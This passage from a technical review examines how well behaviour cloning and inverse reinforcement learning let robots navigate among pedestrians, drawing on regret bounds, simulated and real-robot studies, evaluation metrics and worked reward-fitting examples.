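The last bracket is the ordinary imitation gap, which more recordings can reduce. The middle bracket is what the agent could already gain by deviating from the expert's recommendations, which the learner cannot control. The first bracket compares how the learner and the expert handle the deviation. Recordings in which nobody deviates provide no information about this comparison.

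Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learner copies the expert's behaviour exactly in every situation the expert visits. The value gap is zero, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, because one agent's deviation leads to a situation that even unlimited recordings of the expert would not contain.

They then assume that each possible situation makes up at least a share β of the expert's visits. Under this assumption, both cloning and inverse reinforcement learning have a regret gap of at most the order of uTe/β, and the gap is that large in the worst case. The rough count in the third section gave about 32 million arrangements of three neighbours in a crowd. Even if all of them appeared equally often, 1/β would be about 32 million, so the bound would be useless for any realistic error rate.

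Inverse reinforcement learning does no better here. With a single agent, it has a better guarantee than cloning because the learner practises in the environment and observes the consequences of its own mistakes. But practice doesn't show the learner how the expert would have responded to another agent's deviation. Tang and colleagues propose one algorithm that removes the 1/β factor by giving more weight to recorded situations that deviations would make common, but it still needs every situation to appear in the data. Their other algorithm extends DAgger by asking the expert what to recommend after each possible deviation by each agent, which would require a great deal of labelling even for a small crowd.

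Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, replace the requirement that the recordings cover everything with a weaker one. They study two players with opposed interests whose recorded strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. For each player, they find the strategy that works best against a clone of the other. They then divide how often each situation would arise if the player used that strategy against the original opponent by how often it arises in the recordings. The sum of the two players' largest ratios is a coefficient C.

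Freihaut and colleagues' bound on cloning is proportional to C/√N, where N is the number of recorded games. When each player has only one best response to the other, C stays small as the data grow, and cloning should work well. When a best response can lead to a situation that never appears in the recordings, C is infinite. They prove that every method relying only on recordings then fails in some game, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the game's rules. An equilibrium protects each player against a change by the other alone, so the recordings need not show what happens after both players leave it. Two cloned agents can easily both leave it because both are imperfect.

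Being able to ask the expert removes the dependence on C, but the more widely applicable of the two interactive algorithms needs up to 256 times as many questions to halve the remaining gap. Cloning needs about 4 times as many recordings to do the same under its bound. In a small simulated game, cloning failed and the interactive algorithm succeeded when C was infinite, but cloning could be more efficient when C was finite.

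Pedestrians differ from these players in ways that make the theory too pessimistic. They share an interest in avoiding collisions, and few look for weaknesses in a robot's policy to exploit. Real recordings also contain mistakes, so awkward situations are usually rare in them rather than absent. But deviations can cause trouble without being strategic, as Yao and colleagues showed in tests with people who merely ignored the robot.

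A policy may also not need to learn every situation separately. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) measures coverage by features, which are numerical summaries of a situation and an action. In the games it studies, where these features have a simple linear structure, the resulting coverage coefficient is never larger than the one based on individual situations. This supports the earlier argument that a policy can learn from a variable such as time to collision instead of memorising millions of arrangements.

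Short times to collision are rare in the recordings, however. In the third section's illustration, people came within half a second of colliding about 65,000 times less often than they would have by chance. If someone who ignores others brought such encounters back to the chance level, the ratio in C would be about 65,000. Because the bound shrinks only as 1/√N, offsetting that ratio would take about four billion times as many recordings. The real requirement may be far smaller, since the bound is only an upper limit. Staged trials in which one participant refuses to give way would reduce the ratio itself by making such encounters a larger share of the data.

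## How do cloned policies perform in unfamiliar crowds?

Theory can limit a cloned policy's losses but can't predict how often the policy will walk into someone, so researchers have to put it in control to find out. Xu and Karamouzas did this in simulated crowds of only clones, and a team from two American universities tested a cloned policy on real robots.

### A crowd of clones

Xu and Karamouzas cloned their policy from 300 of the 434 people in the UCY "students" recording, which shows pedestrians crossing an open part of a campus. They tested the clone in three artificial layouts. In the circle, which has a 4 to 6 metre radius, agents start around the edge and walk to the opposite point. In the corridor, two groups start at opposite ends and swap sides. In the square, agents start on all four sides and cross. The corridor and the square are 8 to 12 metres across.

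Each crowd had 20 or 24 agents, all running the same policy. The comparison included ORCA, a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a reward shaped partly by the clone. Every method ran on the same 50 trials, and the table gives the average share of agents that reached their goals.

| Layout and number of agents | ORCA | Clone | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with the clone in the reward |
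|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 20 | 91% | 40% | 97% | 100% |
| Circle, 24 | 71% | 23% | 96% | 99% |
| Corridor, 20 | 100% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| Corridor, 24 | 100% | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| Square, 20 | 100% | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| Square, 24 | 100% | 58% | 88% | 97% |

The clones that reached the goal walked an average of 3.8 to 7.3 metres further than the straight-line distance, compared with under a metre for every other method. The clones' energy efficiency, which compares progress towards the goal with the effort spent, was close to zero. Many of them therefore seem to have wandered, as well as bumping into one another.

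The researchers' definition of goals may explain some of the wandering. Each demonstrator's goal was their last recorded position, so almost nobody in the training data walks past their goal and has to turn back. Under the reward formula, an agent has arrived only when its centre is within 10 centimetres of the goal. If the test used the same threshold, a clone that missed by 20 centimetres would have had to turn back with almost no training examples of how to do so.

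### Using the clone as an adviser

The most successful policy learned partly from the clone that had done so badly by itself. Xu and Karamouzas used knowledge distillation, in which the outputs of one trained network help to train another. Their agents received a bonus for arriving and a penalty for colliding. On every other step, the reward was

r = 0.02 exp(−0.85 ‖a − f(o)‖) + 0.08 exp(−0.85 ‖v − v\*‖)

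Here a is the agent's chosen action and f(o) is the action the clone would have taken from the same observation. The agent's new velocity is v, and v\* is a velocity of 1.3 metres per second straight towards the goal. (The published formula leaves out the minus signs, but without them agents would earn more by ignoring the clone.)

An agent earns 0.02 from the first reward term if it does exactly what the clone would do, and still earns 0.013 if its velocity differs from the clone's by 0.5 metres per second. Matching the clone provides at most a fifth of the reward for a step, so the agent loses little by choosing a different action when the clone's would lead to a collision. The agent also learns from its own mistakes in the simulator, which the clone could not do.

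Xu and Karamouzas tested the two terms separately in the 24-agent circle. With only the clone's term, agents did worse on success, extra distance and energy efficiency. Using both terms gave the best overall results. The clone therefore provided some useful information about how to walk, but it worked poorly without a separate incentive to head for the goal.

The clone may have contributed less than the table suggests. The ordinary reinforcement learning policy used an earlier paper's reward, which encouraged agents to arrive as fast as possible. The gap of 3 to 9 percentage points between the two reinforcement learning policies therefore reflects both the clone's advice and a different reward for speed.

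The clone may have helped more with walking style. When two agents met head-on, ORCA agents stopped in the middle and ordinary reinforcement learning agents turned aside early. Agents trained with the clone turned later, much as people did in a motion-capture experiment. In a simulation of the original campus scene, their speeds, turns and distances from neighbours were also closer to the recording than the other agents' were. But the clone had learned from that same recording, so the campus result is evidence of human-like movement only in a familiar place. A hand-written simulation rule derived from the 1/τ² law also reproduced the scene well.

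### Is the circle a fair test?

Circle crossing is difficult because all 24 agents head for the centre at once, a situation few people ever encounter. The crowd is not especially dense. In a circle with a radius of 5 metres, 24 agents average 0.31 per square metre, compared with 0.38 in the UCY campus scene. ORCA's success rate also fell, to 71%.

The corridor and the square are better evidence against the clone. All the ORCA agents got through, so the layouts were passable, but at least 36% of the clones failed. Collisions were also easier to avoid than in a real crowd, because each agent was a disc only 20 centimetres wide, narrower than most people's shoulders.

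The scoring exaggerates the number of separate mistakes. Agents that collided stayed in place as obstacles for the rest of the trial, although real people who bump into each other usually walk on. If two clones collided in the centre of the circle and four others then walked into them, all six counted as failures, even though the last four might have got through if the first two had moved away.

Every neighbour was also a clone, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about a single cloned robot among people who can step aside.

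The two reinforcement learning policies had another advantage because they had trained in these same three layouts with 6 to 20 agents, so only the 24-agent crowds were new to them. The results show that practising in a layout works better than copying people recorded elsewhere, but not whether the policy with the clone in its reward would cope in a layout it had never practised in, such as a staircase or a station concourse.

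### From campus drives to staged encounters

In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) used the SCAND recordings of people steering robots around a campus in Texas. At many points in the recordings, they gave an ordinary route planner a goal 10 metres ahead on the driver's path. They then compared the planner's route with the driver's using the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point on either path lies from the other path. They classed a route as socially compliant if this distance was below a threshold, which they set at 1 metre.

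The best of four planners was move_base, a standard package for robots. It stayed within 1 metre of the driver's path in over 80% of scenarios, although it was the only one with no special rules for people. In about 5% of scenarios, the planners were more than 3 metres from the driver's path. Raj and colleagues inspected 50 of these scenarios and found that many required more sophisticated reasoning. In one, the robot had to approach a queue carefully and predict that the people in it would make room.

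They then cloned a policy from SCAND. It stayed closer to the drivers' paths than move_base did on SCAND drives held out of training. They also tested both in encounters staged in a laboratory, where people met the robot at an intersection, approached it head-on or walked ahead of it. The clone did much worse in these encounters, while move_base did about as well as before. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, adds that the clone still outperformed move_base in the most challenging of the staged scenarios.

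The drop is good evidence that the clone depended on familiar conditions, but it doesn't show which ones, because the place and the encounters both changed. The laboratory walls, rather than the people, may have caused the drop. Staging the same encounters on the original campus paths would help separate the two explanations.

Raj and colleagues also built a hybrid planner. They trained a classifier to predict when move_base would stay close to the driver's path. The robot used move_base in those situations and otherwise used a clone trained only on cases where move_base had strayed from it. On both sets of recordings, the hybrid did about as well as the better of its two parts.

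All these scores use the driver's path as the correct answer, though Raj and colleagues acknowledge that other paths may also be acceptable. An unacceptable path can also score well, because a path 90 centimetres from the driver's may go straight through a bystander. The Hausdorff distance also doesn't measure timing, so a robot that waits for a child to cross can get the same score as one that follows the same line without waiting.

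The playback test is also open-loop, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that move_base could complete 80% of the drives by itself.

### What people thought of the robots

Raj and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the robots. They used a wheeled robot at George Mason University and a legged one at the University of Texas at Austin. Ten people took part in each scenario and met each of the three systems five times, in a random order. After each run they answered four or five questions, such as whether the robot got in their way. Higher scores in the table are better.

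| Robot and encounter | move_base | Clone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

On the wheeled robot, the clone was better than move_base at passing someone head-on but much worse at the intersection and the doorway. In many runs, it failed to reach the goal or the researchers had to step in to prevent a collision. In one head-on run, it avoided the person but then couldn't get back to its route, as you would expect from covariate shift, and drifted towards a wall until somebody stopped it.

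The legged robot's results are more favourable to cloning, since people preferred the clone to move_base in two of the three encounters. Raj and colleagues suggest that move_base did worse because it did not let the robot sidestep. But in one doorway run, the clone avoided the person and then got lost.

The hybrid had the highest rating in four of the six comparisons and came close in the other two. But it also had a hand-written safety rule that switched it to move_base for a few seconds whenever it got too close to an obstacle. Some of its advantage may have come from this rule rather than from using the clone selectively. A clone with the same rule would have been a useful fourth system to test.

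Karnan reports a more favourable result for cloning. In an indoor test, 14 people rated a clone trained on SCAND at 4.39 out of 5 for social compliance and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for move_base. The test covered only two situations, one with a person standing in the robot's way and one with a person walking towards it. The clone also received move_base's planned route as an input, which helped it find the goal. Its ratings suggest that cloning can work well for a simple encounter with one person, especially when a separate planner provides the route.

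### Why small displacement errors can mislead

A policy with a low displacement error can still cause a collision, because the error is averaged over the whole path and a collision takes only a moment. Suppose a recorded path has twelve points. One policy plans a path through empty space that stays 0.4 metres to the side of the recorded one, so its average error is 0.4 metres. Another matches ten points exactly and swerves 0.6 metres towards a bystander at the other two. Its average error is only 0.1 metres, but it may hit the bystander.

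An open-loop test also hides the consequences of an error, including other people's reactions to it. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters for eight methods of predicting other road users' movements, using a simulator with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each predictor supplied its forecasts to a planner that controlled a car, and the researchers scored the car's safety, speed and smoothness. They compared this driving score with the predictor's static displacement error, measured on a fixed set of recordings from the same simulator, and its dynamic displacement error, measured during the drives in which the car relied on that predictor.

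A correlation of −1 between displacement error and driving score would mean that lower error always went with better driving. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0 for static error with a simple planner. With a more sophisticated planner it was about +0.65, so less accurate predictors tended to go with better driving, although this trend was not statistically significant. With dynamic error, the correlations were about −0.77 and −0.51, respectively.

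Tran and colleagues conclude that a "dynamics gap" accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simple planner and 70.3% with the other. The gap arises because each predictor changes how the car drives, which changes how others respond and therefore what the predictor has to predict. The recordings came from the same simulator, so a change of place or population can't explain the mismatch. But the study tested only eight predictors, and the percentages are not shares of a whole. On the same measure, scoring the best of several guesses instead of a single guess removed 70% of the mismatch with the simple planner, so the two effects must overlap.

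Computing time also affected driving scores. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-velocity predictor scored highest, at 0.753, and the slowest predictors scored about 0.53. When the researchers slowed the simulator to a thirtieth of real time, a recurrent network scored slightly higher than constant velocity. An accurate forecast is less useful if it arrives late, and displacement error doesn't measure that delay.

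In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate prediction did not always lead to better driving, even when the other road users could not react. They tested six prediction networks in 50 driving scenes with replayed traffic. The network that ranked fifth for accuracy had the best driving score when paired with a planner that prepares for several possible futures. It collided in one scene and a larger version of the same network collided in four, but those numbers are too small to establish which is safer. A clearer result is that a simpler planner still collided in 12% of scenes when the researchers gave it the other road users' true future movements, so better prediction could not have prevented those collisions.

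### Does the same hold for policies and pedestrians?

A predictor supplies forecasts to a planner, whereas a cloned policy outputs the agent's own movement. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) is therefore closer to cloning, because it examines policies that output a car's own planned path. It reports that plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres away) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres).

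This comparison could be misleading, since slow, congested streets might produce both short plans with small errors and more collisions. A second result avoids this problem by comparing two policies on the same drives with and without small adjustments to their plans. Adjustments of only centimetres raised the policies' closed-loop scores by 16.5 and 9.5 points, even though they moved one policy's plans slightly further from the human path. Bad behaviour was most concentrated in the middle of the planned paths, so a score taken only at the end point would miss much of it.

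In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) compared motion predictors on a real robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. In one condition, three people walked naturally between the corners. In the others, one person either walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot or suddenly turned back. A network trained on the ETH recordings predicted people's movements more accurately than a constant-velocity model when it could make 20 guesses. With three people, its average error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 for constant velocity. But the robot was no safer or quicker with the network. Each predictor had only 10 or 20 trials in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

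In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) did find a benefit with a delivery robot and one to three pedestrians. When the robot used another network trained on ETH, its smallest distance from a single person averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.31 with constant-velocity prediction, and it finished sooner. With two and three people, it still kept further away but took 26% and 14% longer, respectively. Each average comes from only three or four runs. Together, the two studies suggest that better prediction can help a robot among people, but that the improvement in displacement error is a poor guide to how much it helps.

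*Measuring What Matters* (2025) argues that displacement error is often sufficient where road users interact little, as on a motorway. The metric is least reliable in the encounters that make crowds difficult.

Open-loop tests can also cover some of the situations that follow a mistake. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) scores its pavement policy separately on ordinary drives and on observations altered to show the robot off course. The second score would expose a cloned policy that cannot return to its route, but it doesn't show how pedestrians would react as the robot returned.

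### What counts as a realistic crowd?

Closed-loop tests have their own weaknesses, because the tester has to choose how the other pedestrians move. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier navigation benchmarks. Five control pedestrians with ORCA, the social force model or both, and one replays recordings.

Simulated people who follow ORCA can give way too readily. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent that avoided nobody was safer in an ORCA crowd than the ORCA agents were. A cloned policy could do well in such a crowd by walking straight ahead while everyone else moved out of its way. *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) compares three ways of generating crowds. ORCA produced the fewest collisions, but its crowds differed most from real ones in density and path shape.

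Replayed pedestrians never make way for the robot. When Wang and colleagues had a simulated robot follow the exact path of the person who filmed the video, the simulator recorded a collision in 28% of episodes, so a clone that copied the person perfectly would fail just as often. The person presumably didn't walk into something that often, so errors in the reconstructed positions or overly strict collision rules probably caused most of the failures.

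More recent cloned pedestrians have done better than Xu and Karamouzas's. Xia and colleagues trained a diffusion model to reproduce recorded paths and used it to steer simulated people with jointed bodies. In eight indoor scenes with 3 to 15 people, these pedestrians succeeded 88.7% of the time, and 7.8% collided with one another. When the social force model, a hand-written rule, chose the paths instead, 74.2% succeeded and 17.2% collided, although this result may depend on how well the researchers tuned the rule. Han and colleagues' cloned robot policy, which succeeded 93.5% of the time, also suggests that cloning need not fail as often as it did in the circle.

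Xia and colleagues' pedestrians had more help than the campus clones. A separate route planner gave each of them a series of waypoints around walls and furniture, so the learned model only had to plan the next few seconds of movement. The model also had a map and planned 5 seconds ahead, while Xu and Karamouzas's clone chose one velocity at a time. Any of these differences could explain the higher success rate. The test compared two ways of choosing paths in the same scenes and did not vary how closely those scenes resembled the training data. It is therefore good evidence that crowds of imitators can remain stable, but it does not show how the same pedestrians would cope with an unfamiliar kind of encounter.

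## Does inferring a reward from the recordings generalise better?

The main argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that people's reasons for moving as they did could still apply in an unfamiliar encounter, even though it may call for a movement that nobody in the recordings made. Someone who dislikes both delay and brushing past strangers will walk straight across an empty plaza, wait at a busy doorway and keep close to the wall in a corridor. A policy cloned on the plaza has no examples of waiting to copy at the doorway. A reward such as "reach the goal soon and keep clear of others" could apply in all three places, and a planner can use it to work out what to do in each.

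Inverse reinforcement learning can also learn from what people avoid, which behaviour cloning cannot do directly. It compares the recorded paths with others that walkers could have taken. If hardly anyone took a shorter path that meant brushing past a stranger, the inferred reward will penalise brushing past strangers.

Henry, Vollmer and colleagues made an early attempt to apply the idea to crowds in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (2010). They wanted a robot to learn how people balance arriving quickly against moving with the flow and avoiding dense areas. They built on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and later studies of crowds have also used.

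### Fitting a reward to recorded paths

The designer first chooses features, which are numbers that summarise a path. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) uses the time taken, the squared speed and squared acceleration summed over the path, and two terms for closeness to people and to obstacles. The closeness terms sum 1/d², where d is the distance, so a second spent half a metre from someone counts four times as much as a second spent a metre away.

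Let f(x) be the list of features of a path x, and w a list of weights, one for each feature. The path's reward is the weighted sum w·f(x). The weights on time and closeness are usually negative because people tend to avoid both.

Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the recordings. The maximum-entropy method chooses the most random of them, so that it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. If f̄ is the recorded average, the method maximises −Σ p(x) ln p(x) while requiring that Σ p(x) f(x) = f̄ and Σ p(x) = 1. The standard technique for such problems gives each requirement a multiplier, here w and α, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

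−ln p(x) − 1 + w·f(x) + α = 0

Rearranging this shows that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

p(x) = exp(w·f(x)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(x)) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A path whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the average log-probability of the recorded paths, which is w·f̄ − ln Z(w). The gradient of this quantity is

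f̄ − Σ p(x) f(x)

or the recorded features minus the features that the current weights predict. If the recorded walkers spent less time close to others than the model predicts, the next update makes closeness more costly. The updates continue until the two averages match.

The predicted average is hard to calculate because it involves every possible path. Henry and colleagues divide the floor into a grid. Their algorithm works backwards from the goal, adding up the exponentials for all paths from each cell to the goal. It also works forwards from the start, doing the same for all paths leading to each cell. Combining the two totals gives the expected number of times a walker makes each move. Kretzschmar and colleagues use smooth curves instead of a grid, so they estimate the average from a sample of paths.

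### Two routes past a stranger

Suppose ten walkers each choose between a direct route, which passes close to a stranger, and a detour that takes 2 seconds longer. Let r be the detour's reward minus the direct route's reward. The model predicts that each walker takes the detour with probability eʳ / (1 + eʳ).

If seven of the ten take the detour and the algorithm starts at r = 0, the model predicts 50% and the gradient is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Adding this to r raises the prediction to 55% and lowers the gradient to 0.15. The updates stop when the prediction reaches 70%, at r = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

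The fitted reward can also predict people's choices in places that nobody recorded. Suppose we know from other recordings that each second of delay lowers the reward by 0.2. The detour's extra 2 seconds lower it by 0.4, so keeping clear of the stranger must add about 1.25. In a building where the detour takes 4 seconds longer, its advantage is 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45, and the model predicts that 61% of people will take it. If the detour takes 10 seconds longer, the prediction falls to 32%. A policy cloned from the ten walkers would have no examples of how a detour's length affects people's choices.

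If all ten walkers take the detour, no finite r fits best. The predicted probability of the detour is always below 100%, so the gradient stays positive and r keeps growing. Designers prevent this with regularisation, which penalises large values during fitting. For example, they could subtract λr²/2 from the total log-probability of the ten choices, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result for three strengths, again with a cost of 0.2 per second.

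| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Fitted r | Chance of taking the direct route | Longest detour worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 16% | 10 seconds |
| 0.1 | 3.36 | 3% | 19 seconds |
| 0.01 | 5.25 | 0.5% | 28 seconds |

The same ten walkers are compatible with all three rows, so the designer's choice of λ determines how cautious the robot is. Real recordings are similar to this case at short distances because near-collisions are rare.

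Regularisation can also smooth rewards across a map. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network that assigns a reward to every cell of a map. Without regularisation, neighbouring cells could have very different rewards, and the robot sometimes got stuck on a cell that scored higher than everything around it. The researchers therefore penalised differences in reward between neighbouring cells, which builds in their own assumption that nearby places are about equally good to walk through.

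### Different rewards for the same behaviour

In the example with seven detours, the time penalty came from other recordings. The ten walkers' choices alone give only the total difference of 0.85, which could result from a small time penalty and a mild dislike of closeness, or from a large time penalty and a strong dislike of closeness.

| Cost per second | Value of keeping clear | Detour of 2 seconds | Detour of 4 seconds | Detour of 10 seconds |
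|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 70% | 61% | 32% |
| 1 | 2.85 | 70% | 24% | Under 0.1% |

All three rewards fit the recordings of the 2-second detour equally well, but they predict very different behaviour when the detour is longer. Recording people at sites with detours of several lengths would show which reward is closest to the truth, but more recordings of the same detour would not.

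Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards lead to the same behaviour. They study two standard models of noisy but sensible choice, including a maximum-entropy model. If the model of how people choose is correct and the robot uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, they prove that every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one the robot learns. They show that this guarantee does not carry over to a changed environment, which is the case that matters for generalisation.

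One kind of ambiguity they describe matters especially in crowds. Suppose that when someone steps into a narrow gap, the oncoming person makes way 90% of the time and bumps into them otherwise. A reward of 0 for a smooth pass and −10 for a bump averages −1. A reward of −1 for entering the gap, whatever happens next, also averages −1 and explains the same behaviour. If people make way for a robot only half the time, the average falls to −5 under the first reward but stays at −1 under the second. A robot using the second reward would keep stepping into gaps and hitting people.

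The designer can rule out that reward by choosing features in advance that make the penalty depend on contact. Choosing features reduces the ambiguity, but the reward can then generalise only if those features are the right ones.

### Missing features and guessed goals

A distance feature has the same value for a person walking beside you and a person equally close who is about to walk into you. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, therefore added a feature that rises steeply as the time to collision falls, based on the 1/τ² law described in the third section. After they put the features on a common scale, the collision feature had about 7 times the weight of distance in one version of their model and about 20 times in the other.

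This supports the idea that time to collision summarises many different encounters. However, Gonon and Billard found that their reward penalised low-speed contact too weakly. The reward could therefore fail in a queue, where distance can matter more than time to collision.

A missing feature can also distort the weights on the others. Friends may walk half a metre apart for minutes. If the model has a feature for closeness but none for friendship, it may learn too small a penalty for being close to anyone, and the robot may then brush past strangers. Kretzschmar and colleagues include a feature for walking through a group, but a robot can use that feature only if it can recognise which people belong together.

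Goals cause similar problems. In their prediction tests, Kretzschmar and colleagues took each person's last recorded position as the goal. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) does the same. Suppose a woman crosses a station hall, curves to one side to read a poster and then leaves by the main exit. If the model takes the exit as her goal from the start, it has to account for the curve with the features it has. If people were standing near the straight line to the exit, the model would attribute the curve to them and overestimate how much she wanted to avoid them. If a man waited for a friend before leaving, the model would underestimate how much he wanted to save time.

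Kretzschmar and colleagues also describe a way to estimate a person's destination during an encounter. The method evaluates each possible destination by how plausible the person's path so far would be under the learned reward. A robot that overestimates people's dislike of closeness could therefore also misjudge where they are going.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats people as noisily optimal: they usually choose well by their own standards, and the worse an option is, the less often they choose it. It therefore interprets a lapse of attention as a weak preference. In the fourth section's example, 90% of walkers sidestep and 10% carry straight on because they are looking at their phones. From those proportions, the method assigns sidestepping a reward that is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If each second of waiting lowers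 the reward by 0.2, a robot maximising this reward would walk straight at someone rather than wait 12 seconds. The walkers with phones never chose between hitting someone and waiting, because they had not noticed anyone.

Limited foresight causes errors too. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a simulated person who chooses between rewards at the top and bottom of a grid but can see only a few steps ahead. The person goes to the bottom because the top reward is out of view. A model that assumes noisily optimal choice would take this as evidence that the bottom reward is not much worse than the top one. In a station, passengers might join a long queue because a kiosk hides a shorter one, and a model could infer that they don't mind queues. In the paper's simulated tests, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

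*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of how people behave can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, while a common noisily optimal model tolerates many kinds and the maximum-entropy model lies between them.

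Learning the model of behaviour from the same recordings is difficult. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm which selects the simplest combined explanation cannot reliably infer both a person's reward and how that person chooses. Someone who walks into people could be careless or could enjoy it, and the recorded path fits both explanations.

These results apply most directly to researchers who want to know what people prefer. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a reward used for imitation can be wrong about people's intentions and still produce good behaviour. A robot that stays on one campus may therefore behave well with a wrong reward. But the argument for using a reward in new places depends on the reward capturing why people moved as they did.

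### Moving obstacles or partners?

Some methods infer a reward for one walker and treat everyone else as moving obstacles. Baghi and Dudek, for example, train their agent among replayed pedestrians, so it cannot learn that its own actions might make an oncoming person step aside.

If two people are walking side by side towards the robot in a corridor, and the robot assumes they will continue in a straight line, every route past them may look blocked. The people would probably make room if the robot moved to one side, but its model does not include that possibility.

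Kretzschmar and colleagues instead model everyone in the encounter jointly, including the robot. Their model separates which side each pair passes on from the exact paths people take. The probability of an arrangement of sides depends on features such as local passing habits, whether someone walks through a group, and how good the best paths for that arrangement are. Within an arrangement, the probability of the exact paths depends on time, speed, acceleration and closeness. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the probability of a whole combination of paths.

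The robot finds the most likely combination and follows its own part of it, updating the plan up to five times a second. In the corridor, it can plan to move right because, in the same combination, the two people make room on the left. This assumes that people cooperate. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider that reasonable in an office, but not in an evacuation, where people may put their own escape first.

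When two people meet head-on, even a correct joint reward can fail to determine which side each will choose. If they share a reward of 0 for passing smoothly and −10 for blocking each other, passing on the right and passing on the left both score 0.

Kretzschmar and colleagues' passing-side feature lets the reward capture the missing preference from the recordings. If 70% of recorded pairs passed on the right and the two arrangements were otherwise equally good, the feature would give right-hand passing an advantage of ln(7/3), the same 0.85 as before. In a country where people usually pass on the left, this preference would bias the robot towards the wrong side, just as copied actions would. But a designer could adjust the passing-side weight with local recordings and keep the rest of the reward, whereas a cloned policy has no separate setting for the custom.

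A shared reward also assumes that everyone gives the same weight to everyone's comfort and progress. Chandra and colleagues give each pedestrian separate weights, so one person can be in a hurry while another is cautious. Their algorithm updates one person's weights at a time. After each update, it uses a game-theory solver to compute how everyone would move, given that each person's best path depends on the others'.

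Giving each person a separate reward is more realistic, but it doesn't determine which side people pass on either, because "both go right" and "both go left" can each be an equilibrium. A robot that meets a stranger also has to estimate that person's reward weights from a few seconds of movement.

### How well have inferred rewards worked?

Some of these studies only predict recorded paths, while others let the learned reward control an agent.

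| Study | Whose reward | Learned from | Prediction test | Closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | One walker | Simulated walkers | – | Same simulator, six runs |
| Kretzschmar and colleagues | Shared by everyone | Four people in a test area; a hotel entrance | Same two sites | Ten replayed scenarios; a few drives with a robotic wheelchair |
| Baghi and Dudek | One walker | One UCY campus recording | – | Replayed people from other UCY recordings |
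| Gonon and Billard | Shared by everyone | A shopping-mall corridor | Same corridor; the ETH university entrance | Five trials with a robotic wheelchair |
| Chandra and colleagues | Separate for each person | ETH and UCY, Speedway and others | Same datasets | – |
| Kathuria and colleagues | The robot | 15 demonstrations at one simulated doorway | – | New start and goal positions at the same doorway |

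None of the closed-loop tests included a policy cloned from the same recordings, so they can show whether an inferred reward works in a new situation, but not whether it works better than cloning.

Gonon and Billard provide the clearest evidence that a reward can carry over to a new place. They fitted theirs to 22 recorded stretches of 4.8 seconds each, less than two minutes of crowd movement in total. Its predictions of paths at the ETH university entrance were more accurate on average than those of a constant-velocity model. The constant-velocity predictions contained 38 collisions between pedestrians, while those from the two versions of the learned reward contained four and none. The recording itself contained two.

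This comparison gives the learned reward an unfair advantage, because its predictions used information that a robot would not have. Gonon and Billard estimated where each person wanted to go by checking which of four exits they mostly faced during the second half of their path. The constant-velocity model used only the starting position and velocity. The lower number of collisions is still encouraging, since knowing a person's exit is not enough to predict a collision-free path to it.

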